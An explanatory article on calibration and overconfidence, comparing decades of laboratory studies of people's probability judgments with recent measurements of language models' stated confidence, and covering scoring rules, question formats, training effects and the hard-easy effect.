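# Overconfidence and round-number probabilities in people and in language models

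## How stated probabilities are checked against the truth

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person or model states match how often their claims turn out true. If they are well calibrated, 80% of the claims they give an 80% probability are true. Weather forecasters were attaching numbers to their own certainty as early as 1906, and since the late 1950s psychologists have asked ordinary people to do the same with quiz answers. Most of those people were overconfident, meaning they claimed more certainty than their accuracy supported. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also state probabilities when asked, and these tend to be too high as well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% in answers of which 79%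 were right. This gap resembles human overconfidence, but it may have a different cause.

### Measuring the error

Measuring calibration takes many judgments. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early experiments, point out that a judge who gives 70% to a claim that proves false may have been reasonable. But if the judge gives 70% to 10,000 unrelated claims and only 25 prove true, the probabilities are far too high. Researchers usually group judgments with similar probabilities, work out what share of each group is true, and plot that share against the group's average stated probability. The resulting line is called a calibration curve, and for a perfectly calibrated judge it runs along the diagonal.

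Take 100 answers from one judge, half of them at 70% confidence and half at 90%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 33 | 66% | 4 points |
| 90% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 14 points |
| Mean 80% | 100 | 71 | 71% | 9 points |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers, here 80 − 71 = 9 percentage points. A negative value means underconfidence. The 90% group gives stronger evidence of overconfidence than the 70% group. If each answer given at 70% really had a 70% chance of being right, the judge would expect 35 correct answers out of 50 and would often get 33 by chance. At a true 90%, the judge would expect 45 and would get 38 or fewer only about three times in a thousand.

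Overconfidence has a weakness as a measure, which is that errors in opposite directions cancel. If 42 of the 70% answers had been right instead of 33, the judge would have had 80 right answers and an overconfidence of zero, while being 14 points too timid in one group and 14 points too bold in the other. Expected calibration error avoids this by ignoring the direction of each gap. Sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

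ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For the answers in the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.09. It equals the overconfidence only because both groups err in the same direction. The result also depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) shows for one recent model that when answers bunch on a few numbers, the result can change with the number of bins.

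A judge who knows almost nothing can still get a perfect calibration error. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero. Our judge could write 71% beside all 100 answers and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use those numbers to tell a safe answer from a doubtful one. The constant judge lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to things that turn out true and things that turn out false.

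### The Brier score

A single number that takes in both qualities comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Weather forecasters of his time could raise their marks under many schemes by forecasting something other than what they expected, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave them no reason to. For a yes-or-no outcome the penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. The 100 answers above average 0.214. (Brier himself added up the penalties for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice the modern ones.)

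Why does it pay to be honest? Suppose the judge believes the chance is q and writes p. The penalty the judge should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The judge's answer does not affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 75% and writes 90% expects a penalty of 0.21, against 0.1875 for writing 75%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Brier remarked that a forecaster could not beat his score by writing only zeros and ones.

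The score also splits into parts. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a division that the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973, and applied to the 100 answers it goes like this:

- 0.2059 is the penalty that a constant 71% would earn (0.71 × 0.29).
- 0.0106 is added for poor calibration, the squared gaps of 4 and 14 points averaged over the answers.
- 0.0025 comes off for resolution, because the 90% answers were right somewhat more often than the 70% answers.

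The total is 0.2140, so our judge does worse than a person who writes 71% every time, despite knowing something about which answers are safer. If the same two groups were relabeled 66% and 76%, the score would drop to 0.2034, which is better than that person's. Relabeling can often repair calibration afterwards, but it can't improve resolution because it doesn't separate answers that the judge has lumped together.

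### Three ways to ask

The numbers also depend on what the judge has to do. In the most common format in laboratory studies, the judge picks one of two answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then rates their confidence in that choice from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because a judge who is less confident than that should pick the other answer. This minimum causes a problem with trick questions, such as Lichtenstein and colleagues' example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If most people pick Ireland, fewer than half of the answers are right, so even the lowest permitted rating is higher than the share of correct answers.

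Alternatively, the experimenter supplies a statement ("absinthe is a precious stone") and the judge states the probability that it is true, from 0% to 100%. A rating of 10% means the judge is 90% confident that the statement is false. If a quarter of the statements rated 10% are true, the judge was overconfident, because only 75% were false. But subtracting the share of true statements from the rating gives −15 points, which looks like underconfidence. Researchers can avoid this error by first converting each rating below 50% to confidence that the statement is false, and then subtracting the share that were false.

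The last format deals with quantities. A judge who is asked for the length of the Nile gives a low and a high figure and should be, say, 90% sure that the true length lies between them. The experimenter asks many such questions and counts how many ranges contain the true value. Alternatively, the experimenter fixes the width of the range and the judge states the probability. In a 1974 study, two weather forecasters named a middle value for the next day's high temperature and then gave the chance that the actual high would fall within set intervals around it. Michael and colleagues used the same approach in LifeEval, a test for models. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Government life tables supply the real probability, so the researchers can check even a single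 answer against it.

### Overconfident about what?

"Overconfidence" has referred to several different mistakes, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. A student who thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she thinks she ranked first when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is too much certainty that one's belief is accurate, even if the belief is that one did badly. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, but 20 of them scored above it, the students are overprecise, and those 20 have also underestimated their scores.

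Moore and Healy found that 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement. About three-quarters of the overestimation studies asked people how sure they were of single answers, and in that design overestimation and overprecision are the same thing. On a two-answer quiz, someone who is too sure that "liqueur" is right overrates their chance of having scored the point and also holds the belief too firmly. Nobody can be too sure of having answered wrongly, because anyone who thought their answer was wrong would switch to the other one. To separate the two, researchers have to ask about something larger than one item, such as a person's total score on the quiz and how certain they are of that total.

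The same limit applies to most of what researchers know about language models. Michael and colleagues, including the same Don Moore, say that their questions about single answers mix the two kinds of overconfidence, so their 9-point gap between confidence and accuracy could reflect either kind or both.

### Reading a model's confidence

There is little evidence of a person's confidence in an answer besides what they report. There is more for a language model, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and at each step computes a probability for every token that could come next. So there are at least three places to look for a model's confidence in an answer.

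Stated confidence is the number the model writes when a prompt asks for one. Token probability is the network's computed probability of producing its answer, given the text before it. Anyone can also ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of the ten are Canberra, that suggests 80%. The answers first need to be grouped by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "the capital is Canberra" count as one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard method that groups two answers when each implies the other. Some researchers also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity.

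The evidence doesn't support treating the token probability as a model's real confidence and the stated number as its report of that confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five openly available models on four sets of questions, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text in front of it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The scores after the bare question made the models look underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, while the scores after the original prompt made them look overconfident in all 20. In 8 of the 20, the change of context also changed whether the stated or the token signal had the smaller calibration error.

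Different ways of measuring a model's confidence also give different results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared them on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Confidence stated in words, using five labels from "certain" to "no idea" that were converted to numbers, had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The worded confidence was well calibrated largely because it stayed close to the overall success rate. The models had at most seven billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But a low calibration error can hide poor resolution in a model of any size, because of how it is calculated.

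### How a model is made, and four places a pattern could come from

A base model is trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly written by people. It continues whatever text it receives and has no particular habit of answering questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by giving it example answers to copy and adjusting it toward the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare pairs. They also set it problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics, and reinforce whatever led to correct solutions. Reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, get much of this last kind of training. In its simplest version, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whatever confidence the model states. Wang and colleagues study versions that also subtract a Brier penalty based on the stated confidence.

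When people and models show the same pattern, the cause may be statistical rather than specific to either. Moore and Healy make this argument using a quiz. A person expects to get about five out of ten and has only a rough sense afterwards of how it went. A sensible estimate will then fall between five and the true score, which is too high for someone who got two and too low for someone who got nine. Such errors can arise without vanity or any other human trait, as long as confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Michael and colleagues offer the same explanation for models.

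Models may also give round numbers because they imitate people. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people who say 50 when they mean 47 are following a convention that listeners understand. A model that learns from human text could pick up the convention without the reasons for it. It is less clear how many numerical probabilities that text contains. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) observes that people naturally express doubt in hedging words and seldom in strict numbers. A model may therefore have learned an assured tone from human writing but had little practice with percentages.

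Post-training could produce the pattern by itself. If the people who compare answers prefer confident ones, the model will learn to sound confident even if the text it first learned from was not overconfident. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

The pattern may instead come from how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence from 0 to 100 and got 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. They also let the models choose between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, two points off for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under those rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models passed in 27% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more. Across all the questions, stated confidence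 and the choice to answer were essentially uncorrelated. Overconfidence that depends this heavily on the response format is hard to treat as a settled trait of the model.

These explanations lead to different predictions, so they can be tested. A statistical cause should affect any noisy judge, including a model whose confidence comes from token probabilities. A habit copied from text should already be present in the base model, while a habit from post-training should appear only after that stage. A habit that the prompt created should weaken or vanish under a different prompt. Several of these causes can affect the same stated probability.

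The error in a stated 90% can both resemble human error and result from training, because the first stage of training consists of imitation. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 humanlike biases, such as framing and anchoring, by taking two base models and training each on the example answers that had been used for the other. These biases came from training, and their patterns followed the base model more closely than the later examples, although the examples did shift them.

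## Overconfidence in laboratory studies of people

The earliest laboratory experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed found underconfidence. In 1957 the psychologist Joe Adams showed ten people forty words, flashing each word ten times with more light each time. After each flash they wrote down the word they thought they saw and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Adams had told them to aim for good calibration, but they were right far more often than their ratings implied, all along the scale. The reviewers warn against reading much into this, because the participants knew that the same word would soon come back in better light and may have been saving their high ratings until then.

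A year later Adams and Pauline Adams showed people pairs of words and asked whether the two were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Fourteen people saw their calibration curves after each of five sessions. By the fifth day, 13 of them had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than on the first, and the average gap had shrunk by 48%. The average gap grew by 36% in a comparison group of six people who never saw their results. The Adamses also found that people were very overconfident after studying a list of nonsense syllables once, and less so after sixteen rounds.

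Stuart Oskamp studied overconfidence in clinical psychology in 1962. He showed 200 personality-test profiles to psychology undergraduates, hospital trainees and experienced clinical psychologists. Half the profiles came from men in hospital for psychiatric reasons and half from those with purely medical complaints. The judges had to say which was which and how sure they were. All three groups were overconfident overall. On their first attempt, the undergraduates were 78% sure and 70% right.

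Oskamp then trained the undergraduates in two ways, both of which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. One group learned four simple rules for reading a profile, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. The other group saw their calibration curves and discussed how to improve them, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

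### The two-answer quiz

Research then nearly stopped for a decade. When it resumed, the usual task was a general-knowledge quiz with two possible answers to each question. In 1973 Hazard and Peterson gave fifty such questions to forty members of the armed forces at the Defense Intelligence School. One question was whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. The participants were substantially overconfident. Lichtenstein got much the same calibration curve from 19 employees of a research institute in Oregon, and so did Phillips and Wright with British students and different questions.

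*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports figures typical of this period. About 60% of the answers that people rated 70% likely to be correct were right, as were about 75% of those they rated 90%. People were right more often when they were surer, but their accuracy rose more slowly than their confidence.

Most individuals also showed this pattern. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, gave 200 questions to 71 people who answered an advertisement in a student newspaper. All but five were at least somewhat overconfident. The researchers had wondered whether women, whom they thought society trained to be modest, would do better than men. The men averaged 76% confidence and 66% accuracy, and the women 72% and 62%, so both groups were overconfident by 10 points.

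### Answers that people called certain

In *Knowing With Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that, on several kinds of question, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they gave an answer a probability of 100%.

Percentages leave little room near 100%, where 99% and 99.9% look almost alike. So the researchers also had people state odds, which have no upper limit. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that their answers were right, 81% to 88% of those answers were right, which would have justified odds between 4 to 1 and 7 to 1. Even at a million to 1, between 4% and 10% of the answers were wrong.

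Fischhoff and his colleagues used a game to test whether people meant these numbers. For every answer that a participant had put at 50 to 1 or higher, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag with 100 white chips and 2 red ones. The participant would pay a dollar for each wrong answer and collect a dollar for each red chip. The game is fair to someone who gets 1 in 51 of these answers wrong, as odds of 50 to 1 imply. Someone who gets 15 out of 100 wrong would pay $15 and collect about $2 on average. Koriat and colleagues report that people trusted their certainty enough to risk money on it.

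In the 1981 study, men gave a probability of 100% to 31% of their answers, and 84% of those answers were right. Women gave 100% to 22% of theirs, and were right on 81% of them. The people who claimed certainty most often tended to be less accurate when they did.

### Ranges that miss the truth

People did worse still when they had to state a range. In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard Business School students to estimate uncertain quantities. Some gave 98% ranges, which leave 1 chance in 100 on each side. Other students gave wider ranges, or ranges that Alpert and Raiffa described only in words:

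| What the students had to give | Truth should fall outside | Truth fell outside |
|---|---|---|
| A 98% range | 2% | 46% |
| A 99.8% range | 0.2% | 40% |
| The lowest and highest possible values | Never | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | No set figure | 38% |

These students knew the basics of decision analysis, yet the truth fell outside their 99.8% ranges almost as often as outside their 98% ranges. This suggests that they made their ranges about equally wide whichever level they were asked for. Their 50% ranges were also too narrow, containing the truth only a third of the time.

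Alpert and Raiffa showed later groups their results and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning to move the outer limits of their ranges further apart. Among business students, the misses fell from 39% to 23%. In a class drawn partly from other departments, they fell from 21% to 9%, still several times the 2% the students were aiming for.

Ignorance of the facts doesn't fully explain such results. In a 1973 study by Thomas Brown, each question came with historical data, such as eight years of consumer prices for a question about the next price level. The truth still fell outside people's 98% ranges 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest figure in the data would have contained the answer. Checking did not help in another study, in which Hession and McCarthy told people to make sure that their middle range covered half the probability.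 Most of those who adjusted it made it narrower.

Measured overconfidence depends heavily on how the question is asked, however. In 1975 Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards had some people construct ranges in the usual way, and the truth fell outside the 98% ranges 34% of the time. Others saw five values for each quantity and stated the probability that the truth was higher than each one. The researchers worked out ranges from those probabilities, and the truth fell outside these 5% of the time. Each group had fewer than ten people, but a 2004 paper, *Subjective Probability Intervals*, supports the result. It reports that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the chance that a given range held the answer instead of producing the range themselves.

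Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared ways of asking people for a range. One is to ask directly for an 80% range. Another is to ask for a figure that the true value has a 90% chance of exceeding, and then for a figure that it has a 90% chance of falling below. That leaves 10% on each side, so both methods should give the same range, but people were more overconfident when they gave a single range. An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern cites one such comparison, in which the single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time and the pairs of limits 57%. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman's explanation is that making separate estimates works rather like considering the opposite of one's first view.

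Soll and Klayman also found that some of the error comes from inconsistency in how wide people make their ranges. Suppose a person's errors follow a bell curve, and half of their 80% ranges are twice as wide as they should be and half are half as wide. The wide ranges will contain the true value 99% of the time and the narrow ones 48%, for an average of about 73%. The person would look overconfident even though their ranges are, if anything, too wide on average. But Soll and Klayman conclude that the error comes mainly from ranges that are too narrow for what people know, sometimes only 40% of the necessary width. On the same bell curve, an 80% range that narrow would contain the true value only 39% of the time.

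It is unclear how much people believe in their own ranges. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people produced, for example, 90% ranges, but later estimated that a much lower share, such as 50%, would contain the true value. Yet when Gordon Pitz let six people bet on ranges they had made a few days earlier, they strongly preferred to bet on the middle third of their estimates, even though their record should have made them wary of it. He suspected that their best guess influenced them too much.

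### Why people are too sure

Overconfidence could arise because people weigh the evidence badly, or because they weigh it well but then choose the wrong number to express how sure they feel.

Several experiments are evidence against the idea that people are overconfident mainly because they choose the wrong number to express how sure they feel. People were overconfident when they gave odds, just as they were with percentages. In the 1981 study, half the participants got three pages of instructions that explained calibration with worked examples, and they did no better than those who got the usual short version. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a research program that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked on, describes a test in which people sorted questions into piles they felt equally sure about and then gave each pile one probability, which made no difference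 either. People are also wrong about answers they call certain, and it is hard to blame that on an unfamiliar scale, since everybody knows what "I'm sure" means.

Oskamp had already shown in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) that more information can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. He gave 32 judges, some of them clinical psychologists, the life story of a young man in four installments. After each installment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behavior and attitudes. Each question had five options, so guessing would have produced an accuracy of about 20%. From the first installment to the last, the judges' average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

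Koriat and colleagues proposed a mechanism that would fit this, in which people who lean toward an answer look for evidence for it and neglect evidence against it. If so, making them write down the neglected evidence should reduce their overconfidence. In the first of two experiments, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both answers, and rated the strength of each reason, before choosing. In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

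| Reasons that people wrote down | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All they could find, for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One for and one against | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a reason in favor changed almost nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of one. That result also makes extra effort an unlikely explanation for the improvement. Finding a reason against was harder, and 11 people had to be dropped from that group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons.

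The first experiment gave the larger effect, but less than half of it came from lower confidence. Average confidence fell by 2.3 points, and accuracy rose by 4 points on questions of matched difficulty. Thinking about the reasons seems to have helped some people find a better answer. A single contrary reason had a modest effect. The Brier score's penalty for poor calibration fell significantly, from 0.015 to 0.009, but the 2-point drop in overconfidence was not statistically significant.

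People's confidence in their chosen answer correlated strongly with the strength of the first reason they gave for it (0.66), but hardly at all with the strength of the first reason they gave against it (−0.02). So even people who had just written down an objection gave it little weight when deciding which of their answers to trust most. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to list objections lowered confidence in general, without changing how people ranked one answer against another.

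But asking people for reasons against their answers may also act as a hint to give lower numbers. Ruth Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein tried to avoid the hint in 1983, in work that Perceptronics describes. They showed some people a question with one possible answer, and others the same question with a rival answer beside it. The rival answer reduced overconfidence, although nobody had asked people to doubt themselves. This supports the idea that people neglect alternatives unless something brings them to mind. In another part of the study, though, writing down reasons for and against their answers did not help people improve, so the original remedy is less dependable than the first experiment suggests.

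### What feedback could teach

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, trained people in 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Koriat and colleagues report that the 12 participants' overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, on questions about as hard as those in the reasons experiment. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result.

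This quick learning carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. If people had simply learned that their numbers were too high and lowered them, the lesson should have carried over to any quiz with the same scale. Koriat and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing the wrong number is only part of the problem. The Adamses had seen some carry-over in 1961, after four days of feedback on a mixture of tasks: judging the proportion of blue dots, marking statements true or false, and lifting weights blindfolded. On the fifth day, eight people with this training were better calibrated on word pairs than eight without it. The variety may have helped, but the groups were small.

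The effect of training seems to last for months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their trainees between three months and a year later, on 500 questions about populations, distances and dates. The trainees averaged 65% confidence and 67% accuracy, so they were slightly underconfident, while twelve untrained people averaged 74% confidence and 68% accuracy. The trainees claimed certainty for 10% of their answers, and 96% of those were correct. The untrained people claimed certainty for 22% of theirs, of which 85% were correct.

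Eight researchers and assistants who had studied overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, took the same test. All eight were underconfident, by an average of 7 points. They had evidently tried to avoid overconfidence and overcorrected. The trainees' better result may have been partly luck, because the test happened to be about as hard as their training questions, and whether people are over- or underconfident depends on difficulty.

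### How far the results reach

Most of the participants were students, but overconfidence also appeared among military personnel, office staff and people recruited through a state employment service. In one comparison, knowing a subject did not improve calibration. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, got 76% right on both sets, and were equally well calibrated on both.

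Trivia questions, such as what absinthe is, are easy to criticize because people don't need the answers in daily life. Researchers also asked people to judge whether a European or an Asian child had made a drawing, and whether a stock would rise or fall over three weeks. Accuracy was close to chance in both tasks, and people were no more likely to be right when they felt surer of their answers.

Forecasts of public events sometimes looked better calibrated. In a 1975 study, 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, and their estimates were close to perfectly calibrated except for the most extreme ones. But Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor later compared predictions about the coming month with answers to factual questions of similar difficulty and found almost no difference, so calibration does not seem to depend much on whether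 the answer already exists.

There is also little sign that low stakes cause people's overconfidence. Perceptronics reports that raising the stakes made no difference in the studies it reviewed. In a 1974 experiment by Joan Sieber, students assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each question on a classroom exam. They put all their confidence in one answer 77% of the time when the score would not count toward their grade, and 90% of the time when it would. Their calibration also appeared worse when the score counted, although there were too few responses below full confidence to be sure.

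Group averages can hide individuals who judge probabilities well. About a third of the participants in the training experiments used probabilities fairly well on some tasks before any training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had recruited them through personal contacts and suspected that they were an unusual group. The 1981 study supports that suspicion. It used long instructions similar to those in the training experiments, yet only 6 of its 71 participants met the researchers' standard for being "pretty well calibrated".

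Even such counts are uncertain, because a single test is weak evidence of how well calibrated one person is. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a judge who says 80% when the right figure is 70%, and 20% when it is 35%. On a test of 100 questions, that judge could appear perfectly calibrated up to half the time.

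## Why overconfidence grows on hard questions

People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff documented it in 1977. Lichtenstein and colleagues summarize 16 of their experiments and parts of experiments with two-answer questions. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Average confidence was strongly correlated with accuracy (0.91), but it rose less than accuracy did as the tests got easier. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put the point where overconfidence turned into underconfidence at about 75% accuracy.

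In one experiment, researchers gave 50 psychology graduate students a test and compared the strongest and weakest students on the easy and hard questions. The weakest students were badly overconfident on the hard questions but slightly underconfident on the easy ones, where they were 82% sure and 85% right. The strongest students were 71% sure and 69% right on the hard questions, and substantially underconfident on the easy ones. How overconfident someone is on one test is therefore a poor guide to how overconfident they will be on a test of different difficulty.

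Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worried that sorting the results afterwards might have created the pattern. So they put together a hard test and an easy test of 50 questions each and gave them to new groups of 48 and 45 people. The calibration curves were much the same as before. In another experiment they made a task easier by training people. One group studied ten handwriting samples labeled as European or American and then identified 71% of ten new samples correctly. A group that studied unlabeled samples got 51% right and was much worse calibrated.

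Many of the quizzes on which people looked overconfident were fairly hard. In the 1981 study of men and women, for example, participants got fewer than two-thirds of the questions right on average. The same people might have looked well calibrated on an easier quiz, so whether people are overconfident in general depends partly on what causes the hard-easy effect.

### Quizzes full of trick questions

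One explanation is that the people who write the questions cause the overconfidence. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) describes how someone might answer a question such as whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. If they remember the figures, they are certain of the answer. Otherwise they think of German cities in general and look for a clue that separates the two, such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, when only one city in a pair had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident.

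Someone who guesses that a German city with a soccer team is larger than one without, and is 91% confident because the clue is right 91% of the time, will be well calibrated as long as the questions are a fair sample of German cities. But quiz writers like surprising answers. They are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than to ask about Berlin and Rome. Suppose a writer makes up 100 questions that each pair a city that has a team with one that doesn't, and the city without a team is larger in 30 of them instead of the usual 9. People who rely on the clue will still be 91% confident but only 70% right. On this account, the hard-easy effect appears because hard quizzes contain more questions with misleading clues.

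To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 of the 65 large West German cities at random and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

| | General-knowledge quiz | Random pairs of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
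| Right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Right when "100% sure" | 72.4% | 90.8% |

Overconfidence disappeared on the random pairs, except that the students were still wrong about 9% of the time when they claimed certainty. In a second experiment with 97 new students, overconfidence was again small for random pairs (2 to 4 points) and large for the quiz (14 to 16 points).

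The students also estimated how many questions they had got right in each set of 50. On the quiz they estimated about 25 on average and had got about 26, although their ratings of single answers had been far too high. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this, because people know from experience that quizzes are tricky and can use that knowledge when they judge a total. On the cities the students estimated about 27 but had got about 36, so their estimates of totals hardly changed with difficulty either.

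Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions were also much easier than the quiz questions, so the hard-easy effect might explain the whole difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to control for this by picking 50 city pairs that were as hard as the 50 quiz questions. The students were about as overconfident on those pairs as on the quiz. But pairs that many students got wrong are likely to be both hard and misleading, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

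### Noise in the reports

Researchers studying how people revise their opinions compared stated probabilities with the correct ones and generally found people too cautious, while calibration researchers sorted answers by stated probability and generally found people too bold. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) started from this contradiction in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*. They reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on how they sorted it. They reproduced the effect with a model in which people's reports are their true judgments plus random error.

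Suppose a judge answers 200 questions. She has a 60% chance of being right on each question in one half and an 80% chance on each in the other, and she can always tell which kind she is facing. But a quarter of the time she writes one number when she means the other. Of the 100 answers she marks 80%, 75 had an 80% chance of being right and 25 had a 60% chance. About 75 of the 100 will be right, so she looks 5 points overconfident.

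Sorting the same answers by their true chance of being right produces a hard-easy effect, even though the judge's only fault is carelessness in writing down her ratings. She looks 5 points underconfident on the 80% questions, which she rated 75% on average, and 5 points overconfident on the 60% questions, which she rated 65% on average.

Confidence can fail to follow difficulty for other reasons too, and the arithmetic is the same. Take a judge whose confidence moves half as far from 75% as the true chance of being right does:

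| True chance of being right | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Overconfidence if every rating were 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | +10 | +20 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | +10 |
| 95% | 85% | −10 | 0 |

Across equal numbers of the three kinds of question, this judge averages 75% confidence and gets 75% right, and so has no general bias. But a test with only hard questions would show 10 points of overconfidence. In general, if confidence changes by k points for each one-point change in the true chance of being right, overconfidence grows by 1 − k points for each point that chance falls. The last column adds a general bias, which raises overconfidence equally at every difficulty. A single average of overconfidence combines the effects of the slope, k, and the general bias.

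People who are overconfident on hard questions need not be irrational. Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that researchers shouldn't expect even rational people to be perfectly calibrated. Dorst says researchers should first work out how rational people would miss perfect calibration on a given test, then check whether real people do worse.

Harvey (1997) objected that those who explain overconfidence by random error seem to mean something quite different by the word from what psychologists had set out to explain. The careless judge shows why someone might say this. Her slips make her look overconfident or underconfident on particular groups of questions, but on average she is 70% confident and 70% right. People in the quiz studies, however, were often too confident on average.

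### How much survives fair sampling

By 1998, many laboratories had run enough studies to compare chosen questions with random ones. Juslin and his colleagues collected 130 sets of results from two-answer general-knowledge tests. They counted a test as fairly sampled only if its designers had drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the world's countries.

| | Chosen questions | Random questions |
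|---|---|---|
| Sets of results | 95 | 35 |
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence on tests with 65% right | 10 points | 5 points |

People were equally confident on both kinds of test but got fewer of the chosen questions right, as Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted. The last row compares tests of equal difficulty, which addresses Griffin and Tversky's objection. Choosing the questions still doubled the overconfidence. But 5 points of overconfidence remained on the hard tests with random questions, so trick questions can't be the whole explanation.

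The hard-easy effect also persisted among random questions. Overconfidence rose by 0.53 points for every point that accuracy fell, compared with 0.72 points among chosen questions. Juslin and colleagues argue that much of this increase comes from how researchers measure it.

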